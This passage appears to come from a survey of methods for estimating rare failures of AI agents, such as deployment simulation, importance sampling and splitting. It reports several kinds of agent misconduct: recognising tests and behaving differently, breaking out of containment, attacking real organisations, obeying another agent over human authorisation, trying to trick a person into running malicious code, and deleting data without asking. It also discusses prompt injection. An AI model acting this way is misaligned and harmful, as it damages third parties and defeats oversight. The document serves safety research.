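OpenAI has kept using the method, but has had mixed success checking its forecasts. OpenAI states in the GPT-5.6 safety report that it couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulator in the meantime. Running the old simulator alongside the new one would have avoided this. For GPT-5.6 as a coding agent, the simulation predicted that severe actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, would occur more often than with GPT-5.5, and monitoring of employees' real use showed an increase of similar size.

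No outside group appears to have published a test of the forecasts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, borrows only the comparison of evaluation awareness between tests and real traffic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) discusses deployment simulation alongside LURE, a method that replays an agent's real work and adds a test request at the end. LURE can provoke a chosen failure in a realistic setting, but because of the added request, it doesn't measure how often the agent fails in ordinary use.

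### A version with public conversations

Outsiders without access to ChatGPT's private traffic can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected them by giving people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their transcripts. OpenAI's team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

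In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as misreporting what a tool returned. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, since the average error for all the misalignment categories was only a factor of 3.6. Still, the conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of the sample contain at most two user messages, so they have little in common with a long coding task.

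Outside auditors usually can't see a model's written reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in forecasts of misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

### A failure once in 10 million conversations

Deployment simulation is a form of plain Monte Carlo, so it has the same difficulty with rare events. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a sample of 1 million is

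$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%.$$

If a failure occurs in about one in 10 million conversations, testers need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it and about a billion to measure its rate to within 10%. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at a rate of about one in 200,000 messages.

In the Astra comparison, the monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. With no such flags in 54,218 tasks, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of about one in 18,000 on the rate of these actions, assuming the monitor would have noticed them.

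For rarer failures, the team suggests applying the idea of importance sampling to risky conversations. That still wouldn't reveal failures that depend on something missing from the old conversations, such as a tool introduced with the new model.

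## Estimating rare failures in a language model's outputs

Deployment simulation becomes impractical for failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Researchers have adapted importance sampling and splitting to language models to measure these rarer failures. They have one advantage over car testers, who must estimate how other drivers behave, because a language model calculates the probability of everything it writes. It writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

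Let $p$ be the original model and $q$ an altered copy that fails more often. The importance weight of an output $y$ with $T$ tokens is

$$w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{q(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}.$$

Suppose an agent writes "delete the backup", and each word is one token.

| Token | Original model | Altered copy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
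| the | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| backup | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Whole command | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The altered copy writes the command 20 times as often, so each occurrence counts as a twentieth of a failure.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure can be rare because few inputs lead to it, or because the model seldom produces the failing output even when it gets such an input. If $D(x)$ is the exposure distribution over inputs, the failure probability combines both:

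$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x D(x) \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \mathbb{1}\{y \text{ fails}\}.$$

Suppose one request in 1,000 is worded so vaguely that the storage agent deletes the backup 1% of the time. The overall deletion rate is one in 100,000. Some methods search for the vague requests, while others take one such request and estimate how often the agent deletes the backup.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a random input makes a model output a chosen token. The models had one, two or four layers and always output the most probable next token, so only the input was random. The chosen tokens appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then gave each method only 65,536 runs.

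Two of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling, which favoured inputs that made the chosen token more likely. Two others extrapolated from the model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer. The better of these split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different runs, turning 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, but it has to find inputs that cause the event, which Wu and Hilton point out can be impossible. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code computed from its input), nobody can find an input that gives a particular hash, yet the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the code as random.

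In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied multilevel splitting to the same problem. They fit a smooth distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs. The levels mark how close an activation comes to producing the chosen token. The method needs no learned proposal distribution or search for inputs, but the estimate is only as good as the fitted distribution, which may include activations that no real input would cause.

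Their comparison also depended on how they scored errors. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat the recombination method in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. A safety tester would usually prefer to penalize underestimates more. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out that squared relative error instead penalizes overestimates more. An estimate of zero scores 1 and an estimate ten times too high scores 81, so a method that usually misses the failure can look accurate.

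In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply splitting to prompts, using only the model's replies. They turn random numbers into prompts, keep the numbers that led to the most extreme replies, and vary those slightly. With as few as 200 runs, they estimated how often ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced excessively long replies. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the results are useful for comparing models but, as Eshra and colleagues acknowledge, don't show how often such replies occur in real use.

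### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead of searching for the failure. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, suggests that for large $n$

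$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ come from the ten riskiest queries in the test.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-4}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-3}$. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. If it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the probability is $10^{-2.25}$, or about 0.6%, for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

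Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. In a wider set of tests on the single riskiest query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some must have been far off. They also tested misaligned actions, such as seeking power, but only with multiple-choice questions.

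The forecast assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones. It also requires each query's elicitation probability, and a small probability takes many samples to measure. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this sampling by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, and suggested importance sampling as a better solution.

### Sampling from a steered model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, carried out that idea. They adjust the model's activations while it writes, which makes harmful answers more common, and use this steered version as the proposal. Strong steering produces more failures but also more uneven weights, so they limit it in two ways:

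- At each token, they mix the steered model's probabilities with the original's. With an equal mix, no token's ratio can exceed 2, although the limit for ten tokens together is still $2^{10}$, or 1,024.
- After the first few tokens, they can switch back to the original model. Every later ratio is then exactly 1.

They use the cross-entropy method to choose the steering strength, the mix and the switching point. Then they sample from the chosen version, use a judge model to label each answer, and reweight the harmful ones.

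The team tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most probable token. When it generated 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000.

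However, the reference figure is itself unreliable at a rate of one in 10,000. It comes from 10,000 plain samples, which at that rate would contain one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time. The comparison also leaves out requests for which the reference found no harmful answer. The evidence is therefore stronger for probabilities of one in 1,000 and above.

Small changes in wording can change the estimate by more than the sampling error. The team had another model paraphrase the requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request, paraphrasing raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when users ask for the same thing differently.

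### Training an altered copy

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* makes the proposal by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. (They are unrelated to importance weights.) The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw 128 outputs from the altered copy, which starts out identical to the original.
2. Calculate a *surrogate*, a continuous measure of how strongly the copy leans towards the failure, and a penalty for how far its token probabilities have moved from the original's.
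3. Adjust the copy to raise the surrogate minus the penalty.
4. Strengthen the penalty if the effective sample size is below a target, and relax it if it is above.
5. After 300 rounds, freeze the copy, draw new outputs and reweight them.

The penalty is there because frequent failures aren't enough. If a fraction $r$ of the copy's outputs fail, the relative variance of an estimate from $N$ outputs is

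$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right],$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how much the mix of failures differs from the original model's. With $r = 0.5$ and a perfect mix, 100 outputs give a 10% standard error. With $\chi^2 = 3$, it takes 700.

The team tested 319 events with probabilities down to one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). It chose mostly simple events, such as a particular token appearing in the next 50 tokens, so that it could check the answers. The original model gives that token's probability at every step. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears, then averaging the sums over ordinary runs, gives an accurate rate even if the token never appears in those runs.

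The table shows results for GPT-2 Small. The target was for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. Plain sampling misses this target mainly when it finds no events, so it needs about $3/p$ runs to meet it.

| Event | Probability | Plain runs | Reweighted runs | Computing saved, after training costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, anywhere in 50 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
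| Three tokens in a set order, in 10 | 1.25 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| Three tokens in any order, in 10 | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| Three common tokens in a set order, in 10 | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | None; it costs 59 times as much |

For single tokens with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method reduced the number of runs needed on GPT-2 Small by an average of more than 800-fold at every output length. On Gemma-2, with outputs of 10 tokens, it needed 1,445 runs where plain sampling needed 135 million, a smaller reduction than on GPT-2 Small at the same length. The reductions were much smaller for events that combined several tokens. Losing a backup is probably closer to those events, since many different sequences of commands can cause it.

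### Giving promising answers more tries

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid a proposal distribution altogether. Their method resembles splitting:

1. Start 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and let the original model write a few tokens of each.
2. Sort the partial answers into groups, for example ten groups with similar activations.
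3. Resample every group to the same size, here 100, and divide the group's total weight equally among its new members.
4. Continue writing, and repeat until the answers are complete.
5. Add up the weights of the answers that fail.

If a group contains only 5 unusual answers, their total weight is 0.005. After resampling, the group has 100 members with a weight of 0.00005 each, so the test includes 20 times as many samples of that kind of answer. The estimate is right on average however the tester forms the groups, but poorly chosen groups make it less precise.

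The team estimated the probability that a 33-million-parameter story-writing model would write a toxic story, which was 1.24 in 100,000. The best grouping was as accurate as plain sampling with about twice as many samples. It rarely gave an estimate of zero, whereas plain sampling with the same number of samples (14,336) would do so about 84% of the time. Grouping by toxicity score alone was worse than plain sampling, since it is hard to predict how a story will end from its first few words.

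The comparison also included Angell and colleagues' method and a learned form of splitting from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024). The published spreads imply that both were less precise than plain sampling on this task, so Angell and colleagues' gain of 10 to 20 times may not carry over to other tasks. However, a competing team ran this test. The main results on the larger Llama-3.1-8B don't establish an advantage for weighted ensembles either. They cover three of the six categories of harmful requests that the team tested, and in two of those three, plain sampling with the same number of answers would have had about the same spread or a smaller one.

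The benefit is clearer when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after a run and reused the outputs. At the lowest threshold, the estimates from their best versions were within about 2% of the true rate. The two learned methods gave estimates about 60% too low because they had concentrated on the original failure. A company that learns of a new kind of harm could therefore recalculate its old estimates.

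### Weights grow with the length of the run

As in a simulated drive, small changes to the proposal compound over a run, and for agents this is the main obstacle. Testers can measure the effect by the *second moment*, the average squared weight under the proposal. Raising one token's probability from 2% to 4%, and scaling the others down to match, gives

$$\frac{0.02^2}{0.04} + \frac{0.98^2}{0.96} \approx 1.01,$$

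an increase of about 1%. If this happens independently at every step, and those steps have no effect on the failure, the increases multiply:

| Altered steps | Second moment, and so the factor by which the number of runs grows |
|---|---|
| 100 | $1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$ |
| 1,000 | $1.01^{1{,}000} \approx 21{,}000$ |
| 100,000 | $1.01^{100{,}000} \approx 10^{432}$ |

After 1,000 such steps, the proposal would have to make sampling failures more than 21,000 times as efficient just to match plain Monte Carlo. An agent that works for hours can write 100,000 tokens. To keep the factor at 2.7 over that length, each token could increase it by only 0.001%. That would let the proposal raise a token's probability from 0.002% to 0.004%, but hardly more.

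Iterative unalignment controls this growth reasonably well over short outputs. For the single-token events, the saving fell from 1,750-fold at 10 tokens to 949-fold at 50. But 100,000 tokens is 2,000 times longer than 50, and we can infer little from the experiments about what would happen at that length.

For long runs, it is better to leave almost every token unchanged, as Feng and colleagues did with traffic. If the proposal alters only 20 tokens, such as those where the agent chooses between deleting a folder and asking first, the factor is $1.01^{20}$, or 1.2, however long the rest of the run is. But it is hard to know which tokens matter. An agent may have settled on the deletion an hour earlier, when it misread a file name. Angell and colleagues' early switch back to the original model has the same weakness, because it works only if the first few tokens decide the outcome.

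Weighted ensembles avoid the long product, but they have to copy partial runs. For a story this means copying only text, but for the storage agent it also means copying the files, databases and unfinished processes at every checkpoint. The copying is wasted unless the tester has some sign of which runs are heading for a failure.

### Failures labelled only yes or no

A failure such as losing a backup either happens or doesn't, and a safe run may not show how close the agent came to it. Iterative unalignment handles this by separating the definition of failure from the surrogate that guides the search. If failure means that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the surrogate could reward delete commands alone. In some of the resulting runs, the agent would lack those permissions, and the yes-or-no label would count these runs as passes.

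A surrogate that is too narrow does more damage. The storage agent could lose the backup by deleting it, overwriting it or setting it to expire. If the surrogate rewards only delete commands, training may make overwriting and expiry even rarer in the proposal, and the estimate will usually be too low without any warning, as in the two-sided sensor example.

A judge model often labels which outputs are failures, and a few false alarms can dominate the estimate. Suppose the true probability is one in 10,000 and a tester draws 500 outputs from a steered model. Real failures might have weights of about 0.0002. If the judge wrongly flags one ordinary answer with a weight of 1, that answer adds 1/500 to the estimate, making it about 20 times too high. People should check the flagged outputs with the largest weights first. Missed failures are harder to correct. Angell and colleagues warn that a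 capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades the judge, and reweighting can't recover failures the judge misses.

### Access to the model and its tools

Most of these methods require more access than an ordinary customer has, so outside auditors can use them only on open models or with the developer's help.

| Method | What varies | What the tester needs | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
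| Wu and Hilton | Inputs | The model's weights | Single tokens |
| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs | Activations | Single tokens |
| Eshra and colleagues | Inputs | Replies only | Overlong and repetitive replies |
| Jones and colleagues | Inputs, each with its own risk | Output probabilities, or many repeated samples | Harmful instructions and multiple-choice questions |
| Angell and colleagues | Outputs | The model's weights | Single replies |
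| *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* | Outputs | The model's weights | Outputs of up to 50 tokens |
| Liu and colleagues | Outputs | Activations, or only a score for partial answers | Short stories and single replies |

An agent's run also contains replies from tools, whose probabilities nobody knows. These probabilities aren't needed if the original model and the altered copy use the same tools in the same way, because each reply's probability then appears in both the numerator and denominator of the weight and cancels. Angell and colleagues give a formula of this kind for conversations with a simulated user, in which only the model's own turns affect the weight, but they haven't tested it.

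The drawback of this cancellation is that the tester can't make rare tool replies more common. Suppose the agent loses the backup only if the storage server times out halfway through a copy, which happens once in 10,000 runs. Altering the model doesn't make that timeout more likely. The tester could trigger the timeout deliberately, but would then have to know how often it really occurs. If another language model emulates the tools, its token probabilities are available, but they give the chance of a timeout in the emulator, not on the real server.

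None of these studies tested a full agent with tools. Angell and colleagues used models that answer in a single turn without written reasoning. Iterative unalignment was designed with agents in mind, but its longest outputs are about as long as one short command with its arguments.

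## Where the methods fail for AI agents

Engineers have long dealt with robots that work in simulation and fail in reality, and AI agents may simply have the same problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, make the strongest case for this view. They argue that researchers are treating agents' unreliability as something new, although robotics already has names and remedies for it. They define the gap for an agent $\pi$ as

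$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi),$$

where $\psi_s$ is its score in simulation and $\psi_r$ is the same score in real use. They trace the gap to four elements of a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step.

| Element | Example for a robot | Example for an agent | Remedy from robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation (what the system receives) | Camera noise | Typing errors, or a request in another language | Vary these details at random |
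| Action (what it can do) | A motor that responds late | Two tools with the same name | Check each action before it runs |
| Transition (what happens next) | A slippery floor | A tool that times out or returns half a reply | Learn a correction that makes simulated results match real ones |
| Reward (what counts as success) | A score that leaves out part of the job | A score that ignores fees and delays | Add the missing costs to the score |

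The paper's main evidence concerns observation. Software tools often accept values only in English, but agents tend to copy values from the user's request in the user's language, so a call can fail even when the agent picks the right tool. The table gives the share of calls with errors.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10% | 49.5% | 40% | 18% |
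| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36% | 32% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19% |

Every model made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, even though Igbo has far less text to train on, so a poor grasp of the language is probably not the main cause.

The vehicle methods can handle a gap like this. If 10% of Qwen's users write in Chinese and the rest in English, its overall error rate is $0.9 \times 5.5\% + 0.1 \times 46.5\% = 9.6\%$, and a developer can find and fix the fault in a cheap simulator. But they also make assumptions that Liu and colleagues' four elements don't test, and several of those assumptions fail for agents.

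### Agents that recognise a test

A simulated failure rate carries over to real use only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. There is good evidence that language models don't always do this. *Value Leakage* (2026) measures how much models' own values bias their answers. Telling the models in each prompt that it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all of those tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes a measure of how often models recognise a test and adjust their answers. Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%.

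However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Both results can be true, because what a model says is a poor guide to what it has detected. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open models. At the best layer of each model, a simple measure of that activity ranked a random test question as more test-like than a random user message over 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it had noticed a test. The measure hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, though it may just be crude.

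A small calculation shows how much recognition can matter. Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 tasks that it takes to be real and once in 100,000 that it takes to be tests. If it recognises a share $t$ of the tests, the measured failure rate is

$$r_{\text{test}} = \frac{t}{100{,}000} + \frac{1-t}{1{,}000}.$$

The measured rate is half the real one at $t = 50\%$, a ninth at 90%, and about a fiftieth at 99%. More runs don't reduce this error, and neither does a second simulator that the agent recognises just as easily.

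In principle, this fits Liu and colleagues' framework as an observation gap, since something the agent observes gives the test away. But the details that matter are of a different kind. A vehicle simulator has to reproduce whatever affects seeing and driving, such as glare or a wet road. For an agent, a detail with no bearing on the task can change the result if the agent reasons from it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists clues that earlier researchers identified, including test jargon, tools for submitting answers and unusually formal conversation. Random variation, the standard remedy in robotics, may not help either, because an agent can still pick up on whatever all the variations have in common. (Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently in emissions tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to.)

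An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real environment as a simulation. Anthropic had told its model Mythos 5 that a hacking exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but the machine was online. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model noted that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems it had reached gave the year as 2026, and went ahead with what was a real attack. Testers therefore can't assume that such mistakes always make an agent look safer than it is.

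Some researchers are trying to make tests harder to recognise. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) simulated an AI company where a model working as a research assistant could sabotage safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, measured whether models could tell this scenario from real use, and UK AISI built a tool that imitates real deployments more closely. Other researchers alter the model itself. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reduced test recognition in models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, but leaves open whether its method works on the largest models. Like a robot policy retrained for a simulator, the altered model is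 not quite the system customers will use.

It isn't safe to assume that capable agents behave the same in conventional tests as in real use. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. That was reasonable, because nobody knew how to correct the results. The best available remedy is to replay real work, which GPT-5.2 classed as a test about as rarely as it did real traffic.

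### Work that changes as agents improve

Adding up a vehicle's failure rate situation by situation works because the list of situations is bounded and each situation's frequency is fairly stable. A company can draw a robotaxi's service area on a map, and better driving software doesn't make other cars cut in front of it more often.

With agents, the frequencies depend on the system. Writing $M$ for the model and $e_c$ for the share of tasks of type $c$,

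$$P_{\text{fail}}(M) = \sum_c e_c(M)\, P(\text{failure} \mid c, M).$$

Suppose people use the storage agent only for clean-ups, and it loses a backup in one of every 100,000. A new version halves that rate. Because it is more capable, customers also start asking it to move their files between storage companies. These moves make up 5% of its tasks, and it loses a backup in one of every 1,000. The overall rate is then

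$$0.95 \times \frac{0.5}{100{,}000} + 0.05 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{5.5}{100{,}000},$$

more than five times the old one, even if the new version is safer than its predecessor at every task.

Misbehaviour rates also change while a model is in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than it changed from that model to the next. OpenAI also edited the models' instructions while they were in use, so users may not have caused all of the variation. The paper lists other possible causes of shifts in use, such as world events, the time of year and new tools from other companies.

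An agent can also leave its operating domain through its own actions. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a model couldn't reach its fictional target, looked for alternatives and found a real company. Tests of the intended exercise would not have included that company's systems.

Developers can keep measuring by sampling new traffic and updating their forecasts every week. The OpenAI team now thinks its forecasts would have been more accurate if it had sampled only the most recent traffic. Developers can also define an agent's operating domain themselves by restricting its access. If an agent's account can open only one folder, its domain is as definite as a robotaxi's, provided the restriction holds.

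Vehicle developers face a milder version of this problem when they start operating in a new city, which they treat as a new stage with new tests. The same approach should work for an agent with a narrow job and fixed permissions, such as issuing refunds. But a general-purpose agent can take on new kinds of work after every major gain in ability, and the old forecast doesn't cover them. The developer needs to include a row in the forecast for everything else, as with unforeseen situations on the road, and that row may be the largest.

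### Situations chosen by an attacker

An exposure distribution describes how often situations arise by chance. Most road users try to avoid crashes, so a dangerous situation that is rare this month will probably be rare next month. But someone who wants an AI agent to fail will look for the rare situation and repeat it.

Take the reworded request that Phi-4 answered harmfully an estimated 19% of the time in Angell and colleagues' tests. Suppose ordinary users of a service happen on that wording once in 10 million requests, and the service handles a million requests a day. The wording then turns up every ten days and produces a harmful answer about once in 53 days. An attacker who knows it can get one within ten attempts with a probability of

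$$1 - (1-0.19)^{10} \approx 88\%.$$

The attacker sends it 1,000 times a day and gets about 190 harmful answers, 10,000 times the accidental rate. The model hasn't changed, and the estimate for ordinary use was right.

The same applies to prompt injection, where the attacker doesn't need an account with the service, only a web page or an email that the agent will open. The misleading message can also come from another agent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how one of its agents hesitated to act against an outside company because nobody had authorised the action. The agent went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to.

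Replayed traffic already contains attacks, so it can help forecast how often people will keep using old ones, but not how often they will use new ones. Attackers adapt to each model and share what they find, so a wording can go from unknown to common overnight.

A better approach is to search for failures instead of estimating their rate. Adaptive stress testing penalizes improbable moves. For an attacker, testers can instead penalize each move by the time, money or skill it requires. They can then report, for example, that "a skilled team needed 200 hours to make the agent delete a protected file". Such results are useful for comparing versions of the agent, but they depend on the team's skill, and the next attacker may be more skilled or luckier.

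Someone who deliberately steps in front of a robotaxi has to be there in person and stops only one car at a time, whereas an attack on an AI agent can be repeated against every customer with almost no effort. The average failure rate therefore doesn't limit the harm an attacker can do, and developers should report it only for ordinary use. The agent's permissions limit the harm, because they determine how much it can destroy.

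### Copies that fail together

The $3/n$ rule and the error bars for a failure rate assume that runs are independent. Copies of one model share weights, instructions and tools, so whatever makes one copy fail may make the others fail too.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of the storage agent, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing a backup on any given day. The copies might fail independently, or a fault in the storage service might appear on one day in 1,000 and cause every copy to delete a backup.

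| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a day without any | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more on the same day | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of a 30-day trial without any | 1 in 10 trillion | 97% |

The expected number is the same because the average of a sum doesn't depend on how its parts are related, but the chance of a disaster differs by a factor of about 9,000. A company might recover from losing one backup a day, but losing 1,000 at once could put it out of business.

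The last row is the most worrying for a tester. A clean 30-day trial includes 30,000 agent-days, so the $3/n$ rule would put the failure probability below one in 10,000. With a shared cause, the trial really tested 30 days, and the bound is 10%. More generally, if the failures of any two copies have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ copies provide as much information about the average rate as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

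independent ones. A correlation of only 0.01 reduces 1,000 copies to about 91.

The 2026 incidents included both shared causes and failures that spread between agents. Of the six runs in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems, four hit the same organisation, because the fictional company in that exercise had the name of a real one. At OpenAI, the shared cause was a set of tasks that may have had no solution. None of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in one hacking test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that made contact there, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.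 Testing each agent alone could not have revealed this behaviour, because it depended on what the agents told one another.

The best reply is that copies do not behave identically in practice, and the same figures support it. About 500 of the agents on the board did not join the attack, and OpenAI quotes some that refused on ethical grounds. Differences in tasks and conversations make the copies' behavior less correlated, and a developer can reduce the correlation further by releasing updates gradually or using more than one model.

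Robotaxis in a fleet also share faults, such as not stopping for school buses. But the cars meet the situations that trigger those faults at different times and places, and one car's mistake doesn't cause another to repeat it. For agents, it is acceptable to assume that failures are independent when estimating their average number, but unsafe when estimating the error bar or the number of failures on the worst day. Testers should count separate causes of failure rather than runs, and include tests in which many copies of an agent share tools and meet the same fault.

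### Tests that reach real systems

Vehicle simulators are harmless, but in 2026 agents at two leading AI companies did real damage during tests.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. In six of them, models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until July. In the most serious case, the models obtained passwords and a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations that Anthropic had made contact with by the time of its announcement hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic attributes the incidents mainly to a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, because of which machines that both companies believed were isolated stayed connected to the internet. Anthropic's newest model stopped once it recognised that its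 target was real, but an older one, Opus 4.7, continued in all four of its runs despite recognising this.

OpenAI's case was worse because its agents broke out of an environment meant to contain them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, and OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of its teams had seen early signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how serious those signs were. In August, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that agents from both companies had also taken unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, including one that tried to trick a person into running malicious code.

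These tests were in some ways more dangerous than ordinary use because both companies had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT set-up could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same hacking test, so a rate measured without the safeguards can't be used to predict the rate in customer use.

Importance sampling adds to the danger because it deliberately makes dangerous behaviour more common. With plain sampling, supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in a million tasks takes 3 million runs. At Anthropic's rate of 6 in 141,006, even those runs would include about 128 break-ins. Ordinary office tasks should be far safer than hacking exercises, so the real number would be lower, but a vehicle simulator carries no such risk.

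*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) noted that lawyers disputed whether the AI Act covers such incidents. By 6 December, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission had only asked for information and was assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Act exempts research, but people familiar with the matter said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the exemption applies, the law would cover a model in its normal set-up but not tests of it with fewer safeguards.

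Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that better engineering can make testing safe again. Anthropic says checking the internet connections beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped. OpenAI found that its existing monitoring system, which it hadn't applied to these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all tests in which its more capable models use tools. Staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

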